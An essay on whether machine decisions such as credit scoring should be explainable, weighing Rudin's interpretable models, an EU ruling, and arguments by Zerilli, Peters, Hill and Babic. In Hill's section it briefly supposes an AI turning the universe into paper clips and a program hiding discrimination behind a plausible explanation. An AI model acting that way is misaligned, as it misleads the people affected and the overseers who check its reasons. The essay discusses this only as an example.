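Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks companies shouldn't use models that need a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether her case is one of them. Even when the explanation gives the same result as the model, it may use different inputs.

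Her alternative is a model simple enough to read. One of her examples predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or if the defendant has more than three previous offences at any age. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that American courts have used. The rules aren't necessarily fair, but anyone can see that they treat young men differently from young women, and can object to it.

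In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several universities held a competition to explain opaque models trained on real loan data. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, and found it about as accurate as the opaque ones they tried.

The usual reply is that opaque models are more accurate. If a lender judges a million applicants, one more percentage point of accuracy means 10,000 more correct decisions. The reply is strong for photographs, speech and ordinary text, where no model that people can read comes close to the accuracy of the best neural networks. It is weaker for credit scoring, where the data are usually a table of facts about each applicant. Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr argue that many different models often fit such data almost equally well, and that when they do, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

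Newer results on tabular data mostly support her. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so people can look at each curve separately. But in the same year Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a large neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, beat the leading earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. Lenders often have far more rows than that, so the result doesn't settle the matter for credit. A lender should therefore test both kinds of model on its own data before claiming to need an opaque one.

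People who can read a model won't necessarily use it well. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its output better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at. The Court of Justice's objection to sending people a bare formula therefore applies to simple models too.

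### Which explanation meets the court's demand

Of the three tools, a counterfactual comes closest to what the judges described. They suggested explaining how far changes in the data would have altered the result, and one conveniently chosen change would explain little of that. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A company should therefore list the data and report what changing each important item would have done, including items it would rather not mention.

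The woman who scored 30 could receive such an explanation in a few sentences. The lender scored her on her income and her late payments, and she needed 35 points. With a typical payment record, she would have scored 60. With her actual record, her income counted against her, and a typical income would have raised her score to 40. This explanation covers the whole calculation except the score of a typical applicant, and it includes the effect that SHAP hid.

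SHAP or LIME could help a company find the inputs worth mentioning, but their numbers alone don't meet the demand for an explanation. The numbers depend on choices the applicant can't see, and they may not describe the procedure the company applied. If the company asked a language model to write the letter, someone would still have to check the text against the scoring program.

A readable model makes a faithful explanation much easier to write and to check. The table of four scores is such a model, and the explanation above comes directly from it. When a model has hundreds of interacting inputs, a company can test only some of the possible changes, so its letter may be accurate and still miss something important. The ruling doesn't require companies to use readable models, but a company that uses an opaque one must still give the explanation and may have to satisfy a court that it is true.

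None of these methods would have fixed the explanation CK received if, as the Vienna court suspected, it described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet could have explained the other calculation perfectly without telling her why she was refused the phone contract. The GDPR right she relied on covers only automated decisions, so it would not have helped her if an employee had refused her on a hunch.

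## Should machines have to explain themselves better than people do?

An employee who refuses a customer on a hunch may be no better than a scoring program at explaining the refusal. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people demand too much transparency from machines because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

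### The parity argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who make decisions are opaque. They cannot observe the processes behind their decisions, and they explain them afterwards with reasons that may be wrong.
2. We accept their decisions anyway if the reasons are sensible.
3. Developers can make machines at least as transparent as people.
4. How much transparency a decision needs depends on what is at stake, and not on who or what makes it.
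5. It is therefore unjustified to demand more transparency from a machine than from a person making the same decision.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation but object to demanding a kind of explanation that no person could give. In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords wrote that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delayed its use. A judge can't fully explain why she disbelieved a witness, and appeal courts are reluctant to overrule her on such points. If the committee's rule applied only to machines, it could keep a more accurate system out of hospitals and courts.

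Their alternative comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations of behaviour in terms of physics, design, or beliefs and desires. He called the last the intentional stance. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, her friends explain it by saying she is saving for a house, without mentioning her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want machines to explain decisions at a similar level, by reporting which factors counted and how much. A car insurer could tell a driver that her experience lowered her predicted risk and her night driving raised it. It could also tell her that she would have paid the lowest price if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

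However, they think a stricter standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people. This exception could cover many of the cases people argue about, because greater accuracy is the usual reason for replacing a person with a machine.

The claim that people are opaque is true of some decisions and not others. Shoppers didn't notice that an item's position affected their choice, but people choosing homes could often say what had mattered to them. Neither study took place in a court or a bank, so the evidence doesn't show how often judges or loan officers are wrong about their reasons.

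### Faulty designs and unreadable features

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2021) describe two situations in which an explanation from the intentional stance is not enough.

Sometimes a fault in a machine's design leads to a bad decision. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle. An automatic system that relied heavily on this one sensor pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. Engineers could not prevent another crash with that explanation, because they needed to know that a single faulty sensor could make the system push the nose down when it shouldn't.

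Zerilli and colleagues could reply that investigators look beyond ordinary reasons for people's actions too, for example by checking whether a pilot had a stroke. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept a similar point, since they would explain uncontrollable swearing by the neurological disorder that causes it, not by a wish to insult people. But a program is much easier to inspect and change than a brain, and people are more responsible for something they designed.

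This is a good reason to think that how hard it is to find out more matters as well as the stakes. If a lender can easily discover why its program refused someone, it should do so, even though nobody could discover as much about why an employee refused someone.

In the other situation, nobody can put the machine's reasons into words. Suppose an image classifier decides whether a photograph shows a dog partly by calculating

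x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of one pixel. This quantity doesn't correspond to any ordinary belief, such as that dogs have four legs. A tool might offer a readable approximation, but Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that nobody could verify that it was faithful without knowing what the original quantity represents.

They go too far, because a tester can change the photograph and see whether the classifier responds as the approximation predicts. Researchers have also labelled many features inside some language models, including those that helped add 36 and 59. Still, the example shows that developers can't assume that every machine has reasons like a person's. Günther and Kasirzadeh would explain the design instead, but a rejected applicant could do little with a formula like this one. Following Rudin's advice to use a readable model where one works as well would avoid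 the problem.

### Reasons that commit the speaker

Uwe Peters (2022) thinks the parity argument overlooks what people do after they give a reason. Suppose a recruiter tells an applicant that she rejected him because he lacked work experience. She may be wrong about what swayed her. But if she hires someone equally inexperienced next week, her colleagues can accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she may start to consider experience when she hires. Her explanation would then describe her later decisions better than it described the first one.

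Later experiments on choice blindness give this idea some support. When researchers showed people the same pairs of faces again, those who had explained a swapped choice tended to pick the face they had defended. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, people accepted false feedback about their answers to a political question. A week later, their opinions still differed from their original answers, especially if they had given reasons for the false answer.

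A separate tool that explains a program has no such effect on it. Peters imagines a program that uses ethnicity to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and a tool that attributes the program's predictions to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The program will go on using ethnicity, and the explanation will stay wrong until a person notices.

Peters acknowledges that he knew of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. He infers that people usually act consistently with the reasons they give because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. The rarity of such accusations is weak evidence, since a rejected applicant rarely sees how the recruiter treated anyone else. The recruiter could apply her rule about experience in clear cases and decide the close ones by personal dislike. Even if she becomes consistent, this doesn't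 help the first applicant find out why she rejected him.

An organisation can also commit itself on a machine's behalf. A lender could promise to judge customers only on income and late payments, check that its program does so, and replace the program if it doesn't. The promise would then govern the lender's conduct much as the recruiter's reason governs hers.

Peters also warns that familiar wording may mislead people. When a doctor explains a prescription, her patient can reasonably expect her to treat similar patients the same way. If a program gives the same explanation, he may trust it for the same reason, although nothing makes its later decisions consistent with that explanation. A language model's stated reason may affect what it writes later in the same conversation, but a conversation with someone else will normally start without it.

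### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that what remains hidden in a machine is more dangerous than what remains hidden in a person, though he doesn't dispute that machines can be as transparent as people. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, and people have long experience of the decisions they lead to. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals.

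Hill's extreme example is a machine that follows its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human would decide to do, however little she understood her own mind. His more ordinary example is discrimination. People are racist in predictable ways, but a program could disadvantage people in ways that are new and better hidden. It could also give a plausible explanation that prevented suspicion.

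Hill compares AI in general with people in general, and his argument is weaker for some machines. A scoring program that nobody alters can give the same applicant the same score every time, whereas two judges may disagree about the same prisoner. If testers have run the program on a million past cases, they may know its mistakes better than anyone knows a judge's. Hill acknowledges that there might be no relevant difference between AI systems and people if the systems were as uniform, slow to change and predictable as people are. His argument therefore supports stricter checks on new or fast-changing systems. Those checks don't all have to be explanations, and a plausible explanation would be one of the least useful.

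### Feeling that one understands a judge

People may demand less explanation from human decision-makers because they think they already understand them. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested this in three online experiments with about 400 people each. In each experiment, half the participants read about a judge predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews or a radiologist diagnosing a disease from scans. The other half read about an algorithm doing the same job.

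Everyone rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half gave their rating straight away, and the other half first had to explain the process in detail. People who try to explain something often discover that they know less than they thought, so a lower rating after the attempt suggests an illusion of understanding.

| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after trying to explain |
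|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the judge's task | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the recruiter's task | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the radiologist's task | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain lowered the ratings for humans much more than for algorithms. The drop was 2.13 points for the judge and 0.93 points for the algorithm.

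Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human decides in the same way. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending, and told others that people find it very difficult. Participants rated their understanding of how a judge or an algorithm makes the prediction, before and after trying to explain it. Ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points among those told it was easy and by 0.48 among those told it was difficult. Ratings for the algorithm fell by 0.72 and 0.91 points respectively, which did not differ reliably.

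In another experiment, some people first described how they differed from a radiologist. After they tried to explain, their ratings for the radiologist fell by only 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 for people who had not described differences. Both results fit the idea that people rely on their own way of thinking to understand other humans.

The experiments measured how well people felt they understood, not how much they knew. Even after trying to explain, people rated their understanding of the recruiter higher than their understanding of the algorithm, and they may have known more about recruiters. They had to rely on what they already believed, because the researchers told them nothing about how the decision-maker worked.

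Bonezzi and colleagues worry that this illusion could lead societies to reject accurate algorithms in favour of less accurate people. That could happen, but the illusion doesn't show that we demand too much of machines. Someone who discovers that she never understood how judges predict reoffending has just as much reason to demand more from judges as to demand less from algorithms. The parity argument relies on the fact that we accept human decisions, and these experiments give us reason to doubt that we should accept them so readily.

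### Justifying a decision without explaining it

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people should ask whether a machine's decision is justified, and worry less about how the machine reached it. The paper distinguishes motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one example, John gives blood because the blood service will test it for a disease he thinks he may have. This motivating reason isn't a good normative reason, because his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk.

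Babic and colleagues argue that tools such as SHAP and LIME are meant to provide motivating reasons, the ones that actually produced a decision, but fail to do so. People can offer normative reasons, the ones that justify a decision, without seeing inside the machine. An American appeal judge, for instance, usually asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and doesn't investigate what really moved her. Patients trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

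In one thought experiment, a program ranks 100 patients who need a kidney. It puts 50 white patients, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, ahead of 50 black patients, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. Tom, a black patient, is 57th. A list of the program's weights would not make this acceptable to him. The people running the queue would have to justify his place by considerations such as need, the chance of success and the principle that race should not count, and it is hard to see how they could. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from the systems.

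Babic and colleagues are right that a decision can be perfectly clear and still be wrong. They describe an otherwise fair program that lowers a patient's chance of getting an organ by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned this would trust the program less.

But this example also supports the strongest objection to their view. Suppose the driver of the sports car is less likely than most patients to survive the operation. The hospital could justify his low place on the list by his prognosis, and the justification might be sound. A patient with the same prognosis and a grey car would be placed higher, and the hospital could defend that place too. Nobody would detect the penalty from either justification.

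Babic and colleagues could reply that a justification may cover the process as well as the result. But people have to know what a process is before they can justify it, and for that they would need a faithful explanation or tests that happened to include the car. Babic and colleagues also accept that an appeal court should care if a trial judge took a bribe, however good her written reasons were.

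Behrends, Basl and Grant, in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2025), give a moral reason for caring about how a decision is made. They argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, which involves duties about knowledge as well as action, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. If they are right, a good reason found afterwards may not be enough, because it doesn't show that anyone gave the patient proper consideration when the decision was made.

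### What people need explanations for

Whether a plausible explanation is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with it.

To find errors, people need a faithful one. If the program that confused huskies with wolves had come with an explanation about ears and teeth, the students would have been less likely to notice its reliance on snow. Testing can often replace an explanation from the machine. Engineers can feed an aircraft's control system a false sensor reading on the ground and see what it does. But tests reveal only the faults they trigger. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random tests will miss it is

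(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

Engineers who understand the design can choose better tests, so testing works best alongside some faithful knowledge of how the machine works.

A customer who wants to contest a loan refusal needs to know which factors actually led to it, as EU law now recognises for some automated decisions. If the lender wrongly blames her income, she will collect payslips for nothing, or give up because the reason sounds fair. Rerunning the program on altered data would give better evidence than any explanation the program could output, but only someone with access to the program can do that.

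Nobody can rerun an employee's decision in this way. An appeal system can still protect people from a bad human decision by judging the reasons the decision-maker gave. If those reasons are unsound, the appeal can overturn the decision whatever her real motive was. But the decision would stand if she gave a sound reason that was not her real one, so appeals of this kind protect people only when the stated reasons are unsound.

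Blame depends more directly on motives. Suppose two managers reject the same unqualified applicant, one because he is unqualified and the other because he is foreign. The rejection may be justified either way, but the second manager deserves blame, and a plausible explanation would protect her from it. Investigators can't repeat her decision, though they can look for a pattern in how she treated other applicants.

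When a program makes an unjustified decision, Babic and colleagues blame the people responsible for it. Testing could show that the program penalises foreign names, but not whether the company knew this and used the program anyway. Investigators need faithful evidence from documents and witnesses to establish that, and an explanation from the program would add little.

An unfaithful explanation may be good enough for predicting the next case. In Peters's example, people could use age to predict the program's results as long as age and ethnicity stayed correlated in the same way, but they would make mistakes when that changed. People's own reports can also be useful, as when participants' stated priorities predicted most of their later choices of homes. With a machine, it is usually simpler to run the program on the new case. This may take many runs for a language model that picks its words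 partly at random, and earlier tests may be a poor guide if the company has since changed the model.

Even a faithful explanation of a single decision can't justify a policy. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that helped decide which patients in an American healthcare system should get extra resources. It used expected medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. But black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same expected costs, so the program underestimated their needs. Telling a patient that her expected costs were low would have been a faithful explanation, but it would not have revealed this problem. The researchers found it by comparing costs with illness across many patients.

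Repeated testing can therefore provide most of the factual evidence for or against a policy, but it can't settle whether care should go to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most. The people who adopt the policy have to defend that choice.
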